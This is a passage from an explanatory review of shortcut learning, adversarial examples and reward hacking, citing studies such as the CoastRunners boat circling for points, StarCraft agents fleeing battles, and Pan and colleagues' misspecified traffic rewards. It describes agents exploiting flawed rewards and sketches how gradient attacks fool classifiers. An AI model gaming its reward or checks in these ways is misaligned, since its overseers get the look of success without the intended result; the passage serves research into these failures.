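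A classifier can also fail at a new hospital without relying on a shortcut. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network on NIH images and tested it at Stanford. Its average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, but with the cut-off scores that had suited NIH, the share of fluid-filled lungs it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. It still generally scored those patients above patients without the condition, so much of the loss came from a badly placed cut-off. In Hanoi its average AUC was higher than at NIH, which the researchers attributed to cleaner labels.

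### When the unwanted cue is the better one

A small calculation shows why correct labels can favour the wrong rule. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common in its training pictures. The animal's shape indicates the right answer only 80% of the time, because many of the pictures are blurred, while the background does so 95% of the time. For each animal, the two cues' errors are independent.

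The best way to combine such cues is to weight each by its log odds, the natural logarithm of its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong:

- Shape: ln(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.4
- Background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9

The classifier adds each cue's weight to "cow" or "camel" and chooses the label with the larger total. Background has a weight of 2.9 and shape has a weight of 1.4, so the answer matches the background on every picture, even though the classifier also uses shape.

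Now suppose someone uses the classifier where most cows stand on sand and most camels on grass, so that the background indicates the correct animal only 5% of the time.

| Out of 100 pictures | In training | In the new place |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 76 | 4 |
| Only background right | 19 | 1 |
| Only shape right | 4 | 76 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 19 |
| **Best training rule correct** | **95** | **5** |
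| **Shape alone correct** | **80** | **80** |

The classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A rule that used only shape would have been 80% accurate throughout, but in training it would have been 15 points less accurate than the other rule. A better optimizer or more pictures of the same kind would therefore not have produced the shape rule.

The outcome depends on the intended cue being imperfect. If shape always predicted the label correctly, the background could add no information, and a background that was also always right would only match it. D'Amour and colleagues argue that many recognition tasks come close to having a perfect intended cue, because the object contains enough information to determine the label. In medical diagnosis, the image often lacks some of the information needed, and the hospital can supply it, as can ink marks around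 skin lesions. In the original data of Zech and colleagues, the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high for images from Mount Sinai as for images from NIH.

The calculation also explains why changing the mixture works. If the developers add an equal number of pictures from the new place, the background is right in half of the combined collection. Its log odds are then ln(0.5 / 0.5), which is zero, so shape decides every case. In the balanced group of X-rays, the hospital cue likewise had log odds of zero.

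### Are the data part of the objective?

The hospital case doesn't fit neatly into either category. The unwanted rule scored higher in training, which suggests a misspecified objective. But apart from the uneven labelling, the feedback on each image was correct, and training on a different range of situations removed the rule's advantage, which suggests underdetermined generalization.

On one reading, the data is part of the specification. The optimizer works only with a total score over a particular collection of X-rays, and in this collection relying on the hospital raised the score. By choosing the collection, the developers therefore chose an objective that rewarded the wrong rule. This fits DeepMind's essay on specification gaming, which counts the training environment as part of the task. The reading also correctly implies that more X-rays in the same proportions would not help, just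 as more flight lists did not help the assistant that developers scored on price.

On the other reading, only the labels express what the developers want. They wanted the classifier to identify pneumonia correctly, and doing so earned a good score on every image. Someone watching the training would have seen nothing to object to, unlike with the robot arm that flipped its block. The developers would have disliked how the classifier reached its answers, but that affected the results only on images from a different hospital.

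Asking whether a repair changes the data or the scoring function does not settle which reading is right, because either change can have the same average effect on training. To balance two hospitals, developers can leave out some of the X-rays, which changes the data, or keep them all and give some more weight in the training loss, which changes the scoring function. In practice, it is more useful to know that the unwanted cue helped predict the label in training than to know whether to call the failure shortcut learning or specification gaming.

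### Fifty networks with the same score

At the other extreme, the training score doesn't favor one solution over another. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points.

The researchers then tested the networks on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs. Average accuracy dropped to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. How these networks dealt with pixelation therefore depended partly on chance.

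However, the average network lost 56 points, while networks typically differed from one another by only two or three. Chance explains the small differences between copies, but not the large loss they shared. Like any failure that recurs in every run, that loss could come from either a cue that improved the training score or a strong inductive bias. A larger network that had first learned from a much bigger collection of photographs lost less, falling from 86.2% to 55.5%, but its copies also varied more on the pixelated pictures than on the ordinary ones.

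The same happened with networks that detect eye disease caused by diabetes. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, and tested them on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data. Performance varied more among the copies on the new camera type than on the standard test. Two copies had almost identical patterns of confidence on the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones on the new type. A clinic with the new type could not have used the standard test to choose between them.

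## Adversarial examples

An attacker makes an adversarial example by changing a picture too slightly for people to see, whereas pixelation or a new type of camera changes it visibly. Whether a network's fragility under such slight changes is a form of shortcut learning depends on why they work. They might exploit a defect in one particular network, or they might carry real information about the label that people cannot see.

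### Following the gradient

The optimizer uses a gradient to lower the loss by adjusting a network's numerical weights, while an attacker uses one to raise the loss by adjusting the picture. For each number in the picture, the attacker's gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly.

The standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps. If the attacker may change each number by at most ε, a step is

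new picture = clip(current picture + α × sign of the gradient),

where α is the step size and "clip" cuts back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value. To obtain a particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the right one. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, did this to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. With changes of at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels, ten steps produced the chosen wrong answer 99.6% of the time.

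Such small changes can matter because their effects add up. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every number by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, the total changes by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.02.

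Cows sometimes stand on beaches naturally, but the coordinated input changes in adversarial examples are very unlikely to arise by chance, so finding them requires a search. An agent whose reward comes from another network can end up doing this search during training.

### Patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that attacks often exploit patterns that really predict the label. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the huge number of possible pictures or by accidents in the training data.

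They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two categories, the label *y* is either 1 or −1. Two quantities then describe a feature:

- Usefulness is the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) over the data.
- Robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has changed each picture, within the limit, to make *y* × *f*(*x*) as low as possible.

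A feature is useful if its average correlation with the correct label is above zero on ordinary pictures, and robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker alters the pictures within set limits. A useful, non-robust feature helps classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can shift by only 0.1. The table adds a faint pattern to their example. The pattern's original values are so small that scaling multiplies both them and the attacker's shift by 20.

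| Feature | Cat / dog before scaling | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference | 1 / −1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Faint pattern | 0.05 / −0.05 | 1 | −1 |

On ordinary pictures, the two features predict the label equally well. The usual training loss depends only on ordinary pictures, so in the framework of Ilyas and colleagues "no distinction exists" between robust and non-robust features. Training doesn't favor ears and tails over any other pattern that is equally predictive.

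### Two altered training sets

If fragility comes partly from patterns in the data, removing those patterns should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues could not edit the patterns directly, so they used a second network to filter them out. They trained this second network by adversarial training, which means altering pictures to fool the network throughout training and teaching it the right labels for them.

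For each training picture, the researchers took another picture at random and adjusted it until the robust network's last internal layer responded to both pictures in much the same way. They gave the adjusted picture the original's label. This kept the features that the robust network used and made most others useless for predicting the label. The researchers then trained a new network on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

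The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures. The limits apply to the total change to a picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its color values. A total change of 0.5, spread evenly, shifts each color value by about two brightness levels.

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Attacked, limit 0.25 | Attacked, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
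| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on pictures filtered by a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on pictures filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing the pictures therefore provided a good deal of protection with the same training method, though much less than adversarial training did.

The second experiment tested whether fragile patterns are enough to recognise ordinary pictures. It had five steps:

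1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training picture, such as a cat, and choose a new label for it. In one version the label is random. In the other it is always the next category on the list, so that every cat becomes a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
3. Alter the picture slightly until the first network gives the new label as its answer.
4. Add the altered picture to a new training set under its new label.
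5. Train a fresh network on this set alone, and test it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person because the cats still look like cats. The researchers also ran the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals.

| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, nine-group ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
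| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with shifted labels is more surprising. The fresh network got 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures right, where guessing would give 10%, and it gave the shifted label for only 16.2%. If it had learned from what people can see, it would have called cats "deer" and got almost every test picture wrong. It must have learned largely from the tiny alterations, which contained enough of what distinguishes a real deer for the network to recognise deer it had never seen.

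The result reversed when Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the alterations. The fresh network got only 5.8% of the ordinary pictures right and gave the shifted label for 65.5%. An adversarially trained network is much harder to fool within the same limit, so the alterations contained little that predicted the new label, and the fresh network learned from the visible animals.

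The hypothesis also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label pictures. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

These results fit the single-cause view well. A fragile pattern predicts the label much as grass predicts cows, and nothing in the objective penalizes the network for using it. Geirhos and colleagues describe an adversarial attack as a test on the worst possible out-of-distribution data for a particular model. Adversarial examples also depend on human judgement in a similar way, since people decide which changes should not matter.

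### Bugs as well as features

The online journal Distill published six replies in August 2019, along with the original researchers' answers. Two of the replies offered other explanations for why training on apparently mislabelled pictures worked.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) argues that the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. With random labels, a visible feature such as ear shape is initially unrelated to the new label, so even a slight alteration towards "cat" creates a weak connection that a network can learn. Goh estimated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. This is a serious problem for the random-label version, but it does not explain the shifted-label result, because there the visible features are strongly associated with the wrong label and a slight alteration cannot reverse that association.

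Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on a completely mislabelled set of unaltered pictures and found that it could also classify the original test pictures. Wallace concluded that Ilyas and colleagues' experiment was a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this in their reply. A model that links green backgrounds with frogs might label a horse in a field "frog", and a second model trained on that mistake would learn to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs. In their view, a new model can learn from errors only if the patterns behind them are useful.

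Nakkiran's reply was the most direct challenge, because it produced adversarial examples that a new network learned almost nothing useful from. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on the same task and changed the attack so that each step moved the target network towards the wrong answer while keeping the ten others, on average, close to the right one. The resulting pictures fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network gave the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack.

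Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of picture:

| Attack used to alter the pictures | Correct on ordinary pictures | Gave the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Designed not to transfer | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's attack, the fresh network learned from the visible objects and applied the shifted labels, as a person would. The same target network was therefore vulnerable both to the standard attack, which exploited patterns that predict the label, and to Nakkiran's, which exploited quirks of that network alone.

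Nakkiran also showed that fragility can arise without any fragile pattern in the data. The task was to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel value. But one network was trained until it matched 99.9% of its 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

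Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause. They had claimed that fixing bugs will not remove the whole problem. They added that Nakkiran's examples neither transferred nor taught a new network much, which supports their explanation of transfer. The reply is a fair defence of the experiment, but it also shows that the paper's title overstates their claim.

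Nakkiran also objected to the definition of non-robust features. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile feature with the same values on all the real data, so every dataset contains non-robust features by definition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, because researchers extracted them from networks trained on labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights.

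### Ignoring too much

A network can also make the opposite mistake and keep its answer when the object has changed. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with a reversible network, which allows the input picture to be reconstructed exactly from the output. The classifier used only a small part of that output, 1,000 numbers, one for each ImageNet category.

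The researchers combined the 1,000 numbers from one picture with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. They could thus pair almost any visible content with any answer. The network was about as accurate on ordinary pictures as a standard ResNet-18, and a gradient-based attack produced the same kind of failure in a conventional ResNet-152.

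Jacobsen and colleagues blame excessive invariance on cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which Geirhos and colleagues also count among the sources of shortcuts. Excessive invariance therefore fits the single-cause view at least as well as sensitivity to tiny changes does. Jacobsen and colleagues proposed a different loss that discourages the network from leaving information about the label in the part of its output that the classifier ignores.

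However, the two mistakes call for opposite corrections, so one remedy may not fix both even if they share a cause. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer after any sufficiently small change, even though some small changes alter what a picture shows. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more likely than undefended ones to miss changes that mattered.

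### Many features in few dimensions

More recent explanations concern how a network stores information. In this research, a feature is a property that the network represents, such as having wheels, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but a network can represent more than 20 features in it by letting their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

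Overlapping features interfere with one another, but this does little harm on ordinary pictures because only a few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 100 features each overlap with "wheels" by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 increases the apparent evidence for wheels by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5, although no wheel has been added to the picture.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, using small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. An indirect measure also suggested less superposition in adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a realistic network,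 so they could not tell how much of such a network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which each input contained evidence for several classes and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. They could therefore check that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and they closely followed the direction the researchers had calculated from the overlaps between features.

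The overlaps also determined whether attacks transferred. When the inputs were independent, different networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. Strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Stevinson and colleagues found related patterns in image classifiers. An attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause fragility but is not its only cause.

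This complicates the comparison with grass and cows. In the artificial task, every input was legitimate evidence, so there was no misleading cue to learn. The network was fragile because it lacked the capacity to represent the intended rule exactly. By this account, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with.

The two explanations may still be compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the apparently mislabelled pictures could teach a new network because the alterations contained interfering combinations of useful features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested small networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features, even in settings where ordinary training kept all 100. However, the weak features were designed to be easy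 to disturb, and the networks reconstructed their inputs rather than classifying pictures. The experiment shows how the two explanations could fit together, but not that they do so in an image classifier.

### Does one repair fix both failures?

Under the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, a network that learns to use shape need not become harder to attack, and adversarial training need not make networks rely more on shape. We would expect both results if reliance on texture and adversarial fragility were one failure. Repainting a cat with elephant skin changes the picture a great deal, so a network could rely on that texture and still resist every small change. Likewise, the metal marker on an X-ray can be both a shortcut and a robust feature. A network could also recognise objects by their outlines but represent those outlines in a way that small, coordinated changes disrupt.

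Some evidence suggests that the repairs overlap. Ilyas and colleagues mention that training on images without their usual textures made networks more resistant to certain kinds of image corruption. They also discuss research linking resistance to random noise with resistance to adversarial attacks. Lu and colleagues, who started training with blurred pictures, describe the resulting vision as "robust and shape-based". But their method changed blur, contrast and colour together, so it cannot isolate the effect of shape.

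Engstrom and colleagues report that style transfer, the technique that put elephant skin on the cat, fails with an ordinary ResNet but works with an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network evidently represents textures in a form that people recognise. This does not show whether it would label an image "cat" or "elephant" when shape and texture conflict.

A direct test would compare otherwise identical networks by running adversarial attacks on those that favour shape and showing adversarially trained ones images whose shape and texture conflict. Geirhos and colleagues note that changes to the training data have reduced both problems, but the existing fixes are not a single fix. Repainting the photographs makes texture an unreliable cue, while the filtered pictures of Ilyas and colleagues remove patterns that a robust network does not use.

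### A failure of ability or of aim

Fragile patterns raise the score in some cases of adversarial examples but not in others. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 95.25% to 90.83%, which suggests that fragile patterns help there. But Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial dataset on which one rule is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and ordinary training still finds an equally accurate but fragile one. In Nakkiran's squares example, the fragile network scored higher than the robust rule in training because some labels were wrong. In the task of Stevinson and colleagues, the intended rule would have scored higher than the network's own rule, but the network had too few dimensions to represent it.

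Considering the repair does not settle the question either. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each picture with the highest loss an attacker can cause by changing the picture slightly. One can equally well describe this as a change to the feedback, because the network has to satisfy a stricter score, or as a wider range of training situations, because the network sees altered pictures with correct labels.

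In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish goal misgeneralization from a failure of capability, in which an agent can no longer do anything sensible in new conditions. They say that the two are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and mention the dispute over whether adversarial examples are bugs or features. The network has failed at its task if they are bugs, but if they are features, it has skilfully used a pattern that its designers did not want it to use.

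A wrong label alone does not show what kind of error a network has made. Nakkiran's two attacks could make the same network call a cat a deer, and only testing or training other networks on the altered pictures revealed the difference. An agent's behaviour can provide more evidence because it consists of many actions. Langosco and colleagues therefore study reinforcement learning, where they can separate an agent's grasp of how its environment works from its grasp of what earns reward.

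## The boat race: exploiting a reward as written

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat that circled a lagoon instead of racing. Circling took careful steering and timing, so the boat did not lack skill. Later papers on reward hacking often cite this case.

### Three targets in a lagoon

OpenAI had included the game, CoastRunners, in an internal set of racing games for measuring how well reinforcement learning systems play. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a system with a high score would also finish the race, so they used the score as the reward.

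The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

Circling therefore outscored the intended behaviour on the course where the agent trained. The failure appeared without any change in conditions, and more training on that course could only have made the agent better at circling.

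Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns a value to every situation and gives the agent points for the change in value at each step. If the value were the distance covered along the course, a boat would gain points by going forwards and lose them by going back, so a full circle would earn nothing. In CoastRunners the targets reappeared, so the boat earned points again each time it circled.

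The failure depended on the course as much as on the points. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had had no lagoon. Changing the training situations could therefore have removed the failure, as it did for the classifiers, but only by removing the lagoon. If the developers had kept this course and added others, the agent would probably have learned to race on the new ones and kept circling on the original, where circling still scored best.

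OpenAI's own suggestions mostly concern the feedback the agent gets. The agent could imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or people could occasionally judge its attempts. It could also infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games, but OpenAI saw a risk in this. An agent that had learned from games with a small penalty for driving off the road might wrongly treat leaving the road as minor in a game where it was serious. Its developers would then have replaced a misspecified objective with a generalization that the training games left underdetermined.

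### A flipped block and an abandoned battle

The robot arm that flipped a block instead of stacking it looks like the same kind of failure, but the original experiment makes the comparison less certain. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, gave a simulated arm 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego brick and place it on another. A reward for the finished stack alone taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never produced one. The researchers therefore added rewards for intermediate steps:

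| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

They reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. But while they were designing these rewards, one version measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected the grasping reward by turning the brick over.

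If that version used the values in the table, flipping earned a quarter as much as a finished stack would have, but more than anything else the arm had learned to do. In the boat race, by contrast, racing would have remained the worse choice however skilled the agent became at it.

The obvious fix was to measure from the right point. Popov and colleagues also found a way to do without the intermediate rewards. They started the arm at random points along the path that an already trained controller took to a finished stack. From there the arm often came close enough to succeed, so it could learn from the reward for stacking alone. Changing the situations in which the arm trained let them use a simpler reward with less in it to exploit.

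An account from the video game StarCraft II shows how much the way we classify a failure can depend on how it is repaired. It is one of 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected, 16 of them new accounts from the scientists involved. Jakob Foerster recalls training teams of agents to win small battles. The rewards were rising, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched, they saw the agents run out of the area where the learned policy controlled the units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought competently for them.

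Dharna and colleagues class this as an exploit of the environment because the researchers fixed it by stopping the built-in program from taking over. The boundary between the two categories is fuzzy, since the same behaviour would have counted as an exploit of the reward if the researchers had instead penalised agents for leaving the area.

The answer to the repair question is therefore weak evidence about cause in cases like this one, where either kind of change would work. The score question is more useful. Leaving the battlefield raised the reward during training, and the researchers could see on the original map that the agents were not behaving as intended.

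### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a formal definition. Let *J*₁(π) be the total true reward that a policy π collects on average, and *J*₂(π) the total proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

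In other words, an agent could move from π′ to π and improve its proxy score while doing worse at what its designers want. A simplified boat race with invented numbers has three policies:

| Policy | True reward | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the race | 10 | 1,000 |
| Circle the lagoon | 0 | 1,200 |
| Drift at the start | 0 | 0 |

Finishing earns more true reward than circling but fewer points, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The comparison between circling and drifting does not make it hackable, because both earn the same true reward and the definition requires a strict reversal. Without the circling policy, the pair would be unhackable, so whether the points are safe can depend on whether the boat can manage the loop.

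Suppose the developers make the targets return more slowly, so that circling earns only 600 points. Finishing now ranks first on both measures, and the measures no longer rank any two of the three policies in opposite orders. But an agent in training may be unreliable. A boat that finishes half its races and drifts in the others averages 500 points and a true reward of 5. It could raise its points to 600 by circling, but its true reward would fall to 0. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable again, even though a boat that always finished would score higher on both measures than either of these policies.

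Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is very general. If the set includes every policy that chooses its actions at random with fixed probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. With a finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist. Their example is a robot cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen that matter equally to its owner. If the robot either cleans or skips each room, a reward for the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the other two rooms.

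A hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking, since the agent may never find the policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy and requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward when an agent follows that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formalises this definition by calling the proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy does. The circling boat would meet this condition too if the base policy were an ordinary human player.

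Both definitions compare one reward with another, so they cover misspecified objectives but not underdetermined generalization. In the flight-booking example, price and Alice's preferences are a hackable pair. If the true reward is 1 whenever the assistant books the flight Alice would have chosen, the corrected score is identical to the true reward, so the two cannot rank any two policies in opposite orders. The assistant could still learn from the two training lists to favour expensive night flights.

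### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens to such exploits as agents become more capable. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on them, and measured the results by a true reward not used in training. The main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

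The flaws were of three kinds. A misweighted reward includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. A reward with an ontological error uses a different measure for the same idea, such as average speed instead of travel time. A reward with a scope error measures the right thing over too small an area or period.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | Kind | Did true reward fall in larger networks? |
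|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration costs too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes cost too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed replaces travel time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near a junction | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Covid policy | Health costs count too little | Misweighting | No |
| Covid policy | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
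| River Raid (video game) | Smooth movement counts too little | Misweighting | No |
| River Raid (video game) | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No |
| Insulin dosing | Medical risk replaces expected cost | Ontological | Yes, without a sudden drop |

The clearest sudden drop came in a task where cars join a motorway. The designers wanted short travel times but rewarded average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there.

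A calculation with invented speeds shows why stopping earned more reward. Suppose twenty cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, the twenty slow from 100 to 95 km/h and the newcomer drives at 80, for an average of 94.3 km/h. If it never moves, its passengers never arrive, but the average is 95.2 km/h, even counting the stationary car as zero.

Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition, because the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour once its network reaches a certain size instead of getting gradually worse. A developer who tested only the smaller networks would have missed the problem. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector did poorly on at least one task.

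Low correlation between the flawed and true rewards does not explain most of the failures. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some in which the true reward fell. It was usually lower after training than at the start, so a flawed reward can look sound when developers test it on early behaviour and become misleading as the agent improves.

Some of the five failures are more serious than others. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a patient with good insurance might prefer what the larger networks did. In the Covid task, the larger network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by imposing restrictions earlier, but it restricted people before they could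 see a reason for it.

Network size was only one measure of capability. In River Raid, longer training on the misweighted reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it, while larger networks had not caused such a fall. In a traffic task, giving the agent finer control left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. More frequent Covid testing, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect.

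### What greater capability changes

Results for five of the nine rewards support the expectation that a misspecified objective does more harm as capability increases. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reported a scale threshold for reward hacking in language models too.

The other four rewards show that a flaw in the reward does not always make larger networks do worse on the true reward. When Pan and colleagues penalised shooting in River Raid, larger networks shot less but steered better and survived longer, which earned them points for passing checkpoints. Behaviour that scored well on the flawed reward therefore also scored well on the true one. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game went on, but this did not cause a general decline in true reward as networks grew.

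Greater capability can even remove an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the building game Minecraft that learned to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The reward function counted the item, but the agent could not use it to make anything else. They suggest that an agent able to make advanced tools reliably would abandon the trick, because crafting items normally earns far more reward over a whole game. Similarly, the boat with slow-returning targets should stop circling once it can finish nearly every race.

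*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes produces catastrophic results. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. The proof covers agents that know their environment well and maximise the objective, so it does not predict when a real system would become dangerous.

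When a shortcut and the intended rule score equally well, the effect of greater capability should depend on which rule it makes easier to learn, but there is less evidence for this. The larger image classifier that D'Amour and colleagues tested on pixelated photographs lost less accuracy than ResNet-50, but it had also been trained on far more pictures. Pan and colleagues did not vary capability in a task where two rules scored equally well.

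Capability also affects agents and classifiers in the same way. In the pneumonia study, recognising the hospital improved the training score, so a more capable network should have been better at using that cue, just as a more capable driver was better at raising average speed.

### The easiest route to a high score

Someone who believes the two phenomena have a single cause can reply that the boat also took the easiest route to a high score. In other cases too, the program did what was easier. Running off the StarCraft battlefield was much easier than learning to coordinate a team in combat, flipping a brick was easier than stacking it, and pausing Tetris was an easy way to avoid losing.

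The merging cars fit poorly with the idea that networks learn whatever is easiest. Small networks learned the intended behaviour, and only larger ones found the exploit. If ease were the explanation, the small networks should have been the first to exploit the reward by stopping the car.

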